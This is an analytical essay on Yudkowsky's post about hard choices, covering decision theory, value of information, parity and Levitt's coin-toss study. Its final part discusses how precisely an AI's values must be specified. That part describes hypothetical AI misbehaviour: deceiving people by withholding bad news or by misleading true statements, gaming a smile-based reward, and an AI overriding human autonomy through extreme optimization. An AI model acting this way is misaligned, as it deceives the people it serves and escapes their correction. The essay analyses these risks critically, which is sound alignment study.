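# Yudkowsky's "Harder Choices Matter Less" and How Precisely an AI's Values Must Be Specified

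## The post and its two examples: a restaurant menu and a college major

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harder Choices Matter Less* (2008) is a blog post of fewer than five hundred words about indecision. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it on 29 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He argues that when someone cannot choose between two options, the difficulty is a sign that the options are about equally good, so the choice matters little. The first line continues the title and qualifies it: "...or they should, logically speaking."

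A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The gap in a choice is the difference in value between the best option and the next best. The loss is how much worse the chosen option is than the best available one, measured by the true values, which the chooser may not know. Suppose two options are worth 7.0 and 7.1. The gap is 0.1, and whoever picks the worse option loses 0.1, however long the choice took. Choosing by a fair coin would lose 0.05 on average. Further thought can improve on the coin by at most that much, so a chooser who spends more than 0.05 worth of time and worry on the question would have done better to toss the coin.

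The gap compares only the top two options. If a third option worth 2.0 is added, the gap is still 0.1, but anyone who picks the third option loses 5.1. A near-tie means that a careless choice between the top two loses little, but it doesn't limit the loss from picking any other option.

The same quantities matter in a problem Yudkowsky worked on through the 2000s, which is how precisely people must specify the values of a very powerful AI. He uses the term Friendly AI for a very capable AI whose goals lead to outcomes that are good for people. A value target is what an AI's makers mean it to pursue, whether they write it down directly or define it by a procedure. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), uses a procedure. The AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere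 that choosing a slightly wrong value target is nothing like choosing 7.0 over 7.1, where the loss is so small that precision hardly matters.

### Hamburger or hot dog

The post opens with a person in agony between two choices, and Yudkowsky reasons by cases. Perhaps the pros and cons balance, in which case the choice matters very little and "you may as well flip a coin". Or they do not balance, and then the decision ought to be simple. Written out in full, the inference runs like this:

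1. If one option were much better than the other, the chooser would see it and the decision would be easy.
2. The decision is not easy.
3. So neither option is much better than the other, which is to say that the gap is small.
4. Between two options, the loss from a wrong pick equals the gap.
5. So a wrong pick costs little.

Step 4 is arithmetic, but step 1 can fail because it is a claim about the chooser, not the options. A poor judge will find a choice hard even when the gap is wide. Being stuck shows that the gap is not much larger than the chooser's errors in judging it. A diner who can rate meals to within half a point may conclude from being stuck that about half a point is at stake. But if a student can rate careers only to within thirty points, being stuck shows that the gap is probably not much above thirty, so the choice could still matter a lot. Yudkowsky's inference that the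 options must be "around equally appealing" has this weakness, because appeal is how things look to the person choosing.

In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky calls the argument "a bit of a tongue-in-cheek suggestion" and says it suits a restaurant menu better than a college major. The rest of the post examines that difference.

The argument works rather well for the restaurant menu. Obvious choices, such as Yudkowsky's example of Pepsi over Coke, take almost no time, so the choices that take longest probably make the least difference. Yudkowsky says a diner who can't decide between the hamburger and the hot dog may be nearly indifferent either between the two meals or between their *expected* utilities "in your current state of ignorance". An expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

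The distinction hardly matters when choosing lunch. The diner cannot tell from the menu whether the hot dog will be excellent or soggy, but the difference is small. At worst, the diner has one disappointing meal, and there will be another lunch tomorrow.

### The college major

When a student is stuck choosing between two college majors, Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the student lacks knowledge than that they would have no real preference between the lives the majors lead to.

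An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose history is a safe choice worth 6 to a certain student. Chemistry is worth 10 if laboratory work suits her and 2 if it does not, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The expected value of chemistry is then also 6, so on what she knows today, a coin toss is as good as any other method of choosing. But the true values differ by 4 either way, in favor of chemistry if the laboratory suits her and history if it does not. Whichever major she picks, she has an even chance of ending up 4 worse off than with the other, an expected loss of 2. Two options can therefore have the same expected value even when their true values differ a lot, so "it matters little" does not follow from "I cannot decide."

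Yudkowsky advises the student to gather more information, for instance by taking a couple of part-time jobs in the surroundings where she would later work, and to put off agonizing until afterwards. In the example, a summer in a laboratory that settled the question would raise her expected value from 6 to 8. How much she should give up for such knowledge is a separate calculation. But when indecision comes from ignorance, it is a reason to look for more information, provided that this is possible and doesn't take too much time, effort or money.

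Not everyone who has used the argument has been as careful about majors. In a New Yorker passage reprinted in the Vukutu blog post *Hard choices* (2013), Adam Gopnik recalls asking the McGill psychologist Albert Bregman whether to major in psychology or art history. Bregman asked whether the choice was hard. Gopnik said it was, and Bregman told him that in that case it didn't matter. Gopnik counts this among the best advice he ever received. It may have been good advice if he already knew both subjects well and liked them equally, but it would have been bad advice for a student who had barely tried one of them. Bregman could not have known which kind of student Gopnik was just from hearing that the choice was hard.

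Yudkowsky then considers a student who has gathered the information but still cannot decide. He advises this student to list the pros and cons on paper, or to write down the conflicting considerations and decide which is the most important in general. He thinks this is clearly better than a snap decision either way. The advice assumes that the student's considerations have an order of importance to find. If they do, writing them down helps, because a person who weighs them mentally tends to feel each one most strongly while thinking about it.

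In both situations, Yudkowsky recommends something other than picking one of the two options. The student can't decide between chemistry and history, but she can easily decide to take a summer job first rather than choose today without knowing more. Yudkowsky replaces a hard question about which option to take with an easy one about what to do next. This seems to me the most useful idea in the post, more useful than the coin flip.

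### When more thought makes things worse

Yudkowsky gives another reason to stop deliberating, which applies even when a lot is at stake. Some biases grow stronger the longer a person thinks, because extra time gives people more opportunity to rationalize and to imagine rare or extreme considerations whose emotional pull then takes over the decision. His example is someone who accepts a longer commute every working day to have a house with an extra room for Grandma's visit once a year. If the longer commute adds twenty minutes each way over 230 working days, that person drives about 150 more hours a year.

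Unlike in a near-tie, the gap between the two houses may be wide, and the buyer's first impression might well have been right. Deliberating hurt the buyer, because each further round of thought made Grandma's visit more vivid and left the daily drive as dull as before. Yudkowsky recommends that people who expect to outsmart themselves in this way make a snap decision in the direction they already lean, which is probably the one they would end up choosing anyway. He rightly doesn't recommend flipping a coin here, because a coin ignores the first impression, which was the useful information the buyer had.

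The post concludes that agonizing over important decisions has some value, but only while the process is "currently going somewhere, not stuck". This test is easy to apply, but it would not have helped the buyer, whose thinking never got stuck, so it needs to be paired with the warning about rationalization.

### Fredkin's paradox

The central observation is at least two decades older than the post. Marvin Minsky described it in *The Society of Mind* (1986), credited it to his associate Edward Fredkin, and named it Fredkin's Paradox. As two alternatives come to seem more equally attractive, choosing between them can get harder, even though, to the same degree, "the choice can only matter less". Like Yudkowsky, Minsky moves from how attractive the alternatives *seem* to how much the choice *matters*, so the same objection about ignorance applies.

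In *Fashion and Style*, the section of the book where the paradox appears, Minsky uses it for a different purpose, to explain why people have firm tastes in things with no practical point, such as whether a chair has square or round legs. He argues that when ordinary reasons cancel out, hidden rules of style decide. Making each arbitrary choice the same way as before saves mental work, and the harder the decision, the more work it saves. Habit settles the choice, as Yudkowsky's coin does, but it also does so consistently. Minsky's example of driving on the left or the right shows why consistency can matter. Either side would do for a single car, but drivers who share a road need to choose the same one. If each tossed a coin because the two sides are equally good, many would collide.

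The apparent remedy for the paradox, spending time on a decision in proportion to what is at stake, requires the chooser to first estimate the gap between the options, which is what the chooser has been failing to do. The estimate also takes effort, so the chooser must decide how much effort to put into it, then how much to put into that decision, and so on. Nobody can optimize every one of these decisions. People escape the regress by adopting a rule that they do not try to optimize, like a minute for the menu and a month for the house.

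Minsky's rule is to quit reasoning only when fairly sure that further thought will just waste time. Yudkowsky's closing condition is similar. Both rules depend on whether thinking is still producing anything, which a person can often notice without knowing how much better one option is than the other. Neither rule gives the best possible stopping point, because a diner could spend an hour making steady progress in judging the merits of the hot dog. That may be why Yudkowsky allows agonizing only over important decisions.

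Sometimes delay does more harm than picking the wrong option. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, writing about *Buridan's Principle*, describes being unable for a fraction of a second to decide whether to stop at a traffic light that has just turned yellow. He suspects that people drive into telephone poles because they cannot decide in time whether to go left or right. Left and right may be almost equally good, but a driver who doesn't choose hits the pole, which is far worse than either. The advice to toss a coin is serious here, although the driver has no time to do it.

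### Where the post belongs among Yudkowsky's writings of 2008

In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky was writing a long series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* lists 38 posts, from "Heading Toward Morality" to "Invisible Frameworks" of 22 August. It does not include "Harder Choices Matter Less", which was published a week later.

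The posts published around it are of a different kind. A time-stamped list compiled by the GitHub user riceissa, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, places it after "Against Modal Logics" (27 August) and before "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" (30 August) and "Dreams of Friendliness" (31 August). Yudkowsky was thinking hard that week about how to give an AI good goals, and readers who know this may be tempted to take the post as a comment on that subject.

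The post does not support that, since it never mentions AI. It discusses lunch, a degree and a house with a spare room, and the only chooser is a human with ordinary failings. Applying the near-tie argument to an AI's values is therefore an inference, which has to draw on Yudkowsky's other writing and his critics' replies. The inference also has the same weakness as step 1. If an AI's designers cannot decide between two value targets, they can conclude that the gap is small only if they are good judges of what each target would lead to.

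## Human decisions that are hard and still matter

The near-tie argument fails when a person judges the options poorly, and readers of the post soon thought of decisions that almost everyone judges poorly. One listed having children, moving to another country away from family, and taking a job that means losing a relationship. LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, later reopened the post for discussion. In that thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Harder Choices Matter Less*, a reader could not apply the argument to the choices they most associated with agony: whether to break up with someone, whether to jump from a burning building, and which of two children to give up. The last is the choice in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a doctor at Auschwitz tells a mother she may keep one of her children and that both will die if she refuses to choose.

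People can get stuck on such decisions because the options are nearly equal in value, because they know too little about the options, or because the options are good in such different ways that they can't rank them. A person can often tell which by imagining a small bonus for one option, such as a free drink with the hot dog. If the bonus would end the hesitation, the options were nearly equal. If it wouldn't, the person can imagine knowing exactly how each option would turn out. They lack information if that knowledge would settle the choice, but if they would still be torn, the difficulty is in ranking the options. Most of the readers' examples involve both missing information and difficulty ranking the options. A person thinking of emigrating doesn't know what life abroad would be like, and might not know how to weigh it against seeing their parents every week even if they did.

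A choice can "matter" because its options differ greatly or because the options themselves are terrible. One reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that nobody would condemn Sophie for saving one child rather than the other, and that refusing to choose is clearly the worst course. That is right about the difference between the options, but two options can be equally bad and both terrible. In the burning building, by contrast, jumping may be far better or far worse than waiting, depending on the height and on whether a ladder is coming, and the person has no time to find out.

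### Near-ties and wasted time

For small choices between similar things, experiments support Yudkowsky's complaint about agonizing. *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling* (Krajbich, Oud and Fehr, 2014) found that people consistently spent too long on choices between options they liked about equally. *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud et al., 2016) reports two studies in which the incentives favored spending time on problems where the better option paid much more than the other. Participants instead spent too long on problems where the rewards were close. When the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long, people allocated their time better. The cut-off gave no information about which option was better, so it can only have helped by saving time.

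One theory of how long a person should deliberate uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a chooser gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance of evidence reaches a threshold, then picks the option it favors. Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart, in *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, summarize recent work on the best policy. If the chooser knows in advance the size of the gap in value between the options, the threshold should stay constant. If not, it should fall over time, so that the chooser settles for weaker and weaker evidence. The reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's. If the evidence still favors neither option after a while, the gap is probably small.

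The experiments cover a narrow range of choices, though. Bhui (2019) groups the task in the Oud study with others in which the evidence people gather is only correlated with the difference in value. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) propose a model in which people don't waste time on choices that don't matter, and they treat slow decisions between similar lotteries as a puzzle. A more basic limit is that the experimenters set the rewards, so they knew which choices were close. Nobody knows this when someone is deciding about a marriage, and a time limit there could cut off valuable thinking.

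### What it is worth to know more

How much a choice matters under ignorance can be calculated. Let D be the value of moving abroad minus the value of staying, and suppose that a person's beliefs about D follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Here m is how much better moving looks on balance, and s is how far the truth might plausibly lie from that. The value of information is how much better a chooser expects to do by learning more before choosing. If the person could learn D exactly, it would be

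V = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. To see where this comes from, take m to be zero or more. Someone who chooses today moves abroad and expects a gain of m over staying. Someone who learns D first moves only if D is positive, and so expects the average of D with every negative value replaced by zero, which is m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s). Subtracting m leaves V. The same number is the expected loss from choosing today.

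When the options look equally good, m is zero and V is about 0.4s. V is then 0.08 for a menu with s = 0.2 and 8 for a career with s = 20 on the same scale, a hundred times as much. Both choices feel like ties because how torn a person feels depends on m, while the amount at stake depends on s.

A reader argued informally in 2008 that information should be worth most when two options have equal expected values, and that any reading of "harder choices matter less" has to be consistent with this. The claim about information follows from the formula. Each small increase in |m| lowers V in proportion to Φ(−|m|/s), the probability that the option that looks better is really worse. That probability is never zero, so V is highest at m = 0. In the career example, V falls to about 1.7 if one career leads by 20 and to about 0.17 if it leads by 40, which is still twice the value of V for the menu. A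 person may therefore have more reason to investigate a career choice with a clear favorite than a lunch choice without one.

V is only an upper limit, because real information is incomplete and getting it means giving something up. Another reader gave the example of a student choosing between universities on opposite sides of the country, who cannot find out in advance who their roommates and teachers will be. Someone attracted to two people who know each other may lose the chance with one by getting to know the other. If a person with m = 0 has no practical way to reduce s, further thought is worth nothing and they may as well toss a coin, even though the choice matters a great deal and the expected loss is 8.

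The calculation also shows when being stuck is evidence of a near-tie. Suppose the person tries out both careers in four separate trials, each giving an independent estimate of D with a standard error of 20, and the careers still look equal. Then s drops from 20 to about 8.9, and V from 8 to about 3.6. Spending four summers at home worrying about the decision would have left s at 20. Yudkowsky's inference gets stronger when a person learns more and still finds the options balanced, but not when they only think longer or more painfully.

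### Options that resist comparison

Some people would still be torn between two options if they knew everything about both. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in a 2017 paper also titled *Hard Choices*, argues that many important choices are hard for this reason. In her small-improvement argument, you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judge that neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't think it's better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been exactly equal, anything better than the pie would also have been better than the sorbet. So they were not equal, although neither was better.

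Chang concludes that two things can be comparable in a fourth way, besides one being better, the other being better, and the two being equal. She calls it parity. Options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighborhood of value overall. Her main example is choosing between careers in law and philosophy, where a higher salary or a corner office at the law firm would not settle the choice.

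Part of the near-tie argument still holds when options are on a par. If two careers are on a par, neither is worse, so a person loses nothing by choosing one over the other. But the choice may still matter, because the two careers lead to very different lives. Chang thinks that people in this position can create a reason by committing themselves to something one option offers, such as financial security, and that this partly decides who they are. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox and is Ethics a Waste of Time?* applies this to the decision whether to continue life-sustaining treatment for a very sick child. The blog post argues that even if the outcomes are about equally good, long deliberation isn't wasted, because it is how people decide which values to stand by.

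A series of choices between options on a par can also end badly, even if each choice is harmless. Suppose a lawyer with a corner office leaves law for philosophy, and some years later leaves philosophy for a law job without the corner office. At each step, the new career was on a par with the old one, so neither move was a mistake. Yet she has ended up with a worse version of her original job, which couldn't have happened if the options at each step had been exactly equal.

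Critics of parity say that such cases involve only vagueness or ignorance. On the vagueness view, which Chang associates with John Broome among others, "better than" has a blurred boundary, as "tall" does. A man of middling height may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and another centimeter won't change that. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the pie is better than the sorbet, and adding a little cream won't settle it. Chang replies that if the matter were indeterminate, people could rationally settle it at random, and nothing would explain why the choice is hard. Her reply is weakened by her own view that when options are on a par, a person may rationally drift into either one. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) raises this difficulty for several theories of such choices, arguing that if any option that isn't worse than another is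 permitted, it is unclear why choosing should be hard at all.

The ignorance reply is stronger, at least for careers. People can easily tell that pie with cream beats plain pie, because the two differ only in the cream. Comparing pie with sorbet is much less precise, so someone may fail to see that one is better by more than the cream adds. Chang answers that people have authority over what tastes better to them right now, and that in other cases they can be certain enough for practical purposes. The answer is convincing for dessert, but nobody has the same authority over how twenty years as a lawyer would go. A student who says that a raise wouldn't settle the question may not know how much better one career would be.

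Many real choices combine both problems, and for these there is no agreed method of calculating what is at stake. The philosopher Ryan Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, discusses a puzzle devised by Caspar Hare. Two closed boxes each hold a voucher, one for a ski holiday and one for a beach holiday, and a fair coin toss decided which voucher went in which box. You are torn between the holidays, and adding twenty dollars to either wouldn't change that. Someone then adds twenty dollars to one box. Taking that box seems obviously right, since each box is equally likely to hold either holiday and only one has the money. But you know that, however the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in that box to what is in the other. Doody shows that four plausible principles of choice cannot all hold in such cases. The formula for V can't be applied here, because it requires a single number for the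 difference between two outcomes, and someone torn in this way has no such number.

### A coin toss for people who could not decide

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) came close to testing Yudkowsky's coin on major decisions. For about a year from January 2013, his website invited people struggling with a decision to toss a simulated coin for advice. Usually heads meant change and tails meant no change. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later. He had 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Using ratings from people outside the experiment, he classed ten of the questions as important.

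After two months, 63 percent of those who answered had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. On the important questions, the figure was 56 percent. Three quarters of people kept things as they were when the toss came out that way, but only half made a change when it came out in favor of one.

Levitt couldn't just compare people who made a change with people who didn't, because the two groups differed in other ways, such as age and marital status. But chance alone decided who got heads. So he took the difference in later happiness between the heads and tails groups and divided it by the difference in the share who had made a change. On important questions, that second difference was about 11 percentage points. The result estimates the effect of a change on the people the coin swayed. For important decisions, the estimate at two months was a gain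 of 0.55 points with a standard error of 0.50, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. At six months it was 2.15 points with a standard error of 0.65. The happiness scale must have had ten points, because the average answer was about 7, although the paper also describes it as a seven-point scale. For less important decisions, the six-month estimate was −0.08 with a standard error of 0.19.

The results for single questions are much less certain. Breaking up raised happiness at six months by an estimated 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The estimate was 3.2 for moving, with a standard error of 2.8, and −0.5 for having a child, with a standard error of 1.3, so neither shows clearly whether the change helped or hurt. The estimate for quitting a job was 5.2, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale and is probably due in good part to chance.

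There are other reasons for caution. Most participants came through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics*, and he received only 8,159 six-month surveys, partly because the study ended before everyone was due for one. Dividing by 11 percentage points also magnifies errors. If happier people who got heads had been slightly more likely to reply, and this had raised the heads group's average by 0.1 points, the estimated gain would have risen by about 0.9. Levitt looked for this bias in reports from participants' friends and relatives, and found no sign of it on the important questions. He also expects that it would now be hard to get reliable happiness answers from the same participants, because the experiment's purpose is public.

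Levitt points out that people on the margin should be equally happy whichever way they go. If the six-month result is right, undecided people whom the coin pushed into an important change were happier on average, so their options were not nearly tied in happiness. This suggests that they had been too cautious and had misjudged m. In a press release from Oxford University Press, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt's rule of thumb for the undecided is to choose the option that is a change. Yudkowsky's advice to make a snap decision in the direction one already leans would not help overly cautious people, because they lean toward staying. But people also value things other than happiness. Someone who stays in a dull job to support a parent may be less happy for it and still have chosen well.

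The result for less important decisions fits the near-tie argument better, but an average close to zero doesn't prove that each person faced a near-tie. If half of those who made a change gained three points and the other half lost three, the average effect would also be zero, even though everyone had a lot at stake.

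## An AI whose values are slightly wrong

The people who tossed Levitt's coin were choosing by their own values but couldn't tell which option served those values better. An AI might instead foresee the result of every option perfectly and still choose badly, because its utility function differs slightly from the one its makers meant to give it. How much harm this does depends on the sense in which the difference is small.

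### When a small error costs little

Let U be the true utility function and V the AI's. Suppose that V and U never differ by more than a small number ε on any outcome. Let u be the best available option by U, and v the option the AI picks because it is best by V. Then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because v scores at least as high as u under V, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. So the AI loses at most 2ε, measured by the true values.

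If three options are worth 7.1, 7.0 and 2.0, an AI whose ratings are off by at most 0.1 might rate the best option 7.02 and the next best 7.08, pick the wrong one and lose 0.1. It will never pick the option worth 2.0, which it would rate at 2.1 at most. The near-tie argument works for any number of options, because the error can reverse a preference only where the gap is 2ε or less. The proof also covers uncertain outcomes, because if V and U are within ε of each other on every outcome, their averages are too. It holds however capable the AI is.

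The proof holds only if the error is small on *every* outcome the AI could bring about, including outcomes nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky argues for precision because an error can look small to the person who makes it and still be very large on some outcomes.

### The mind that never gets bored

In *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009, five months after the post on hard choices, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all of human morality except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. It would see nothing wrong with this, because it would value the millionth repetition as much as the first.

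Yudkowsky also describes a mind that wants the feelings that go with discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Another mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether that is possible. He rejects the objection that any superintelligence would see endless repetition as pointless, because he thinks human boredom is a peculiarity of how we evolved. Most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was useful, then settle on the best thing they had found.

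Writers on AI use "value fragility" for the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones. People tend to forget that Yudkowsky limits his own version of the claim. He writes, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but holds that more than one possible blow would do so by itself.

The best-known illustration of value fragility, which doesn't appear in that post, compares a goal system to a phone number. Yudkowsky used it in May 2013 in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, written for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argued that getting a goal system 90 percent right does not give you 90 percent of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to him. The LessWrong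 Wiki's *Complexity of value* makes the same comparison with a friend's number, in an undated entry that may be older.

The comparison with phone numbers assumes what it is supposed to show. Phone companies assign numbers without regard to who resembles whom, so a number one digit away belongs to a stranger. But a small difference in values may lead to only a small difference in outcomes. Someone who cares slightly less about music than you do, for example, would probably build a world you would like.

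Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, expresses the idea in bytes. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95 percent of it, depending on which 50 were missing. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the most extreme example, a minus sign in front of the whole utility function. That is about the smallest possible change to the text, and it turns the best outcome into the worst. If true values run from −100 to 100, the flipped function is off by as much as 200. The same piece points out that small changes usually have small effects, but the length of an error in the written definition is still a poor guide to ε.

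### Armstrong's hundred components

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, illustrates this difference with a toy model in *On the fragility of values*. The utility function U has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and equals its smallest component, so an AI maximizing U can't neglect any of them. V is the same function with autonomy left out. An AI maximizing V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U is probably zero too. V is therefore far from U as a utility function, even though their definitions differ by only one component.

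Armstrong then takes the complete U and adds an error W that always lies between 0 and 1. An AI that maximizes U + W achieves a U within 1 of the maximum, because W can't offset a larger loss. (This follows from the 2ε bound with ε = ½, since W is always within ½ of the constant ½, and adding a constant changes no choices.) Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them and fairly robust once the definition is complete. I think that is correct, but it offers limited reassurance to whoever writes the definition, because they can't easily tell a harmless W from a forgotten component.

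How much value is lost when an AI omits a component depends on how the components combine. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among 100 values, and the best division gives one unit to each. The AI omits one value and divides everything equally among the other 99, giving each about 1.01 units. If the outcome's overall value is the minimum of the hundred amounts, it falls from 1 to 0. If it is the sum of their square roots, it falls from 100 to about 99.5, because 99 × √(100/99) ≈ 99.5. Omitting ten values would reduce this sum to 94.9, and omitting fifty would reduce it to 70.7. Under the square-root rule, a goal system that is 90 percent right achieves about 95 percent of the possible value, so the phone number is a bad comparison.

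The 2ε bound holds under both rules, but it is useless under the minimum rule, where V can exceed U by as much as 1.01, which is more than the distance between the best and worst outcomes.

Forgetting a value can be disastrous even when the total is a sum of separate contributions. If each value contributes the logarithm of its amount, the total falls without limit as any one amount approaches zero, so forgetting a value is again a catastrophe. The square-root case avoids this because losing one value completely lowers the total by only one point in a hundred.

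Human values don't seem to follow either rule throughout. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that under the minimum rule an AI might have to refuse a thousandfold improvement in 999 components because it would lower the last one by a thousandth of a percent. Hardly anyone's values work like that. But nearly everything else people value does seem to depend on consciousness. Arbital quotes the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake, including consciousness, truth, friendship, freedom, adventure and good reputation. A future that lacked only good reputation would still be very good, but one without consciousness might be worth nothing. If that is right, an AI's makers should take the most care with the few values that the others depend on.

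Another reader doubted that an omitted value would vanish. The modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it, the reader argued, and an AI might likewise leave people their autonomy because autonomy is useful for other things. Someone in the thread replied that industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules that could exist. Arbital has a better answer, which is that an AI that can only make small changes to the world might well give people a little more freedom to make them happier. A powerful AI with the same goal would look for whatever produces the most happiness, and that might be a vast number of brains held at maximum pleasure.

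### Options that are not on the menu

A diner chooses among edible dishes that a cook has already thought of. A strong optimizer searches for options that nobody has listed, where its errors may be largest.

Yudkowsky made this argument in *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, the day after the post on hard choices. He attacks a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to use human smiles to reinforce an AI's behavior. As Yudkowsky reconstructs the reasoning, happy people smile, so the AI will do more of whatever makes people happy. People reason the same way when they turn up a stove burner to boil water sooner, and it works because the cook watches the pot and adjusts. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing the people around it, but a much stronger one could feed pictures of smiles to its own sensors, or manufacture whatever object counts as a smile and takes the fewest resources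 to make. Tests on the weak AI would therefore go well, and the fault would appear when it was too late to correct.

He then imagines an AI that perfectly understands what people mean by happiness and has happiness as its only goal. Suppose your daughter has left on a ship to colonize a distant supercluster of galaxies. You will almost certainly never hear from her again, but you are proud of her. The ship is then lost with everyone aboard. An AI that valued only happiness would have no reason to tell you. Its goal gives no weight to truth, so it would lie whenever that made someone a little happier. It need not be hostile to truth, just as the chess computer Deep Blue was not hostile to having equal numbers of pieces on white and black squares.

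Such errors do more harm when the AI searches harder. Suppose the true values of all options lie between 0 and 10. An AI rates them correctly to within 0.1, except for one option in a million, which is worthless but which it rates at 100. Its average error is still at most about 0.1. If the AI picks the best of a hundred random options, it has a one in ten thousand chance of finding a badly overrated one. If it searches ten million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it over every good option.

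Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave an early formal treatment of omitted values in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all compete for limited resources. They worked out when endlessly optimizing the incomplete objective lowers the person's utility without limit. This can't happen in the square-root example, where U can't go below zero. They also showed that the person can do better by revising the objective along the way.

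One of Armstrong's readers used the same idea to criticize the phone number comparison. Someone who has to memorize a twelve-digit number in one go will probably get it wrong, but someone who writes it down digit by digit and can ask for corrections will probably get it right. On this view, the fragility comes from loading all the values at once, and training is more robust because it corrects errors as it goes. This seems to me a real weakness in the comparison. But correction works only if people notice the error while the AI can still be changed, and in Yudkowsky's smile example, they don't.

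Current systems mostly learn from data what people want. A reward function scores a system's behavior, and a learned one comes from examples or human judgments. Developers can measure its average error on data like the data it learned from. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a small loss. But whatever level of error developers settle for, there are realistic datasets on which a reward function reaches that level and optimizing it still leads to a large loss. Optimization moves the system toward behavior that the data rarely covered, as in the search through ten million options. Developers often penalize a system for straying far from its earlier behavior, but the paper shows that similar problems persist even then.

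### A disastrous choice can be easy

A person's hesitation between two meals at least reflects that person's own values, whereas an AI's hesitation reflects V. Suppose an AI values happiness and has no term for autonomy. It compares a free society, where happiness is worth 80 and autonomy 100, to a closely managed one, where happiness is worth 90 and autonomy 0. The managed society scores 90 to the free society's 80 under V, and the AI has no difficulty choosing it, even though the free society scores 180 to 90 under U.

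Conversely, an AI that valued only happiness would be indifferent between telling you about the lost ship and hiding it if both left you equally happy, though you might care a great deal which it did. A tie by V is good evidence of a near-tie by U only if the 2ε condition holds, in which case the true gap is at most 2ε. So a safeguard that made an AI consult people only about choices it found hard would miss the managed society.

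### How hard the AI has to optimize

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats value fragility as a claim about extreme optimization. He thinks the idea underlies much pessimism about AI, as an assumption that aligning a superintelligence would take extraordinary technical and ethical precision. The word "extreme" matters because an AI could have imperfect values without pushing any of them to the limit.

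Carlsmith considers an AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness and honesty. Such an AI might count a statement as honest whenever it is literally true, even if it is misleading. As an assistant answering questions, it would sometimes mislead people, who could catch it and complain. The harm would be real but limited, and most of its answers would match a properly honest assistant's. If the same AI controlled the world's resources and tried to produce as much of its kind of honesty as possible, it might fill the world with trivial true sentences. Its values would be the same in both cases, but in the second it would have more options and search them harder.

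The effect of a small error also depends on whether the AI treats honesty as a quantity to produce or as a rule for its own conduct. An AI that follows a slightly wrong rule against lying still refuses most lies and has no reason to fill the planet with honest statements. But if a capable AI has some other goal, it may search for a deception that serves that goal and that its version of the rule permits.

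Carlsmith raises a further difficulty in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). People's values differ at least slightly, and might still differ after long reflection. If slight differences are enough to ruin an optimized future, then a future optimized for your neighbor's values could be nearly worthless by yours. Anyone who finds that absurd should accept that values can differ slightly from their own and still produce a good future, and that an AI's values might also be close enough. Accepting the conclusion instead gives them reason to worry about human power as well as AI.

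Yudkowsky does allow some variation in the value target. In the 2013 post, MIRI describes Friendly AI as a threshold that a project has to reach, rather than something to improve by 10 percent at a time. If two projects both succeeded in giving an AI a value target like CEV, but one had researchers who were 20 percent nicer, Yudkowsky hoped the results would be about equally good in expectation. This near-tie between value targets applies only to projects that have already solved the hard problem of giving an AI such a target.

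### What training achieves

Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic about reaching the threshold. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that developers using present methods can't choose an AI's goals at all. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet things because sweet foods held energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with preferences just as loosely connected to what its developers rewarded. An AI that lacked only boredom would be a remarkable success by comparison, so their argument no longer depends much on whether getting its values 90 percent right is good enough.

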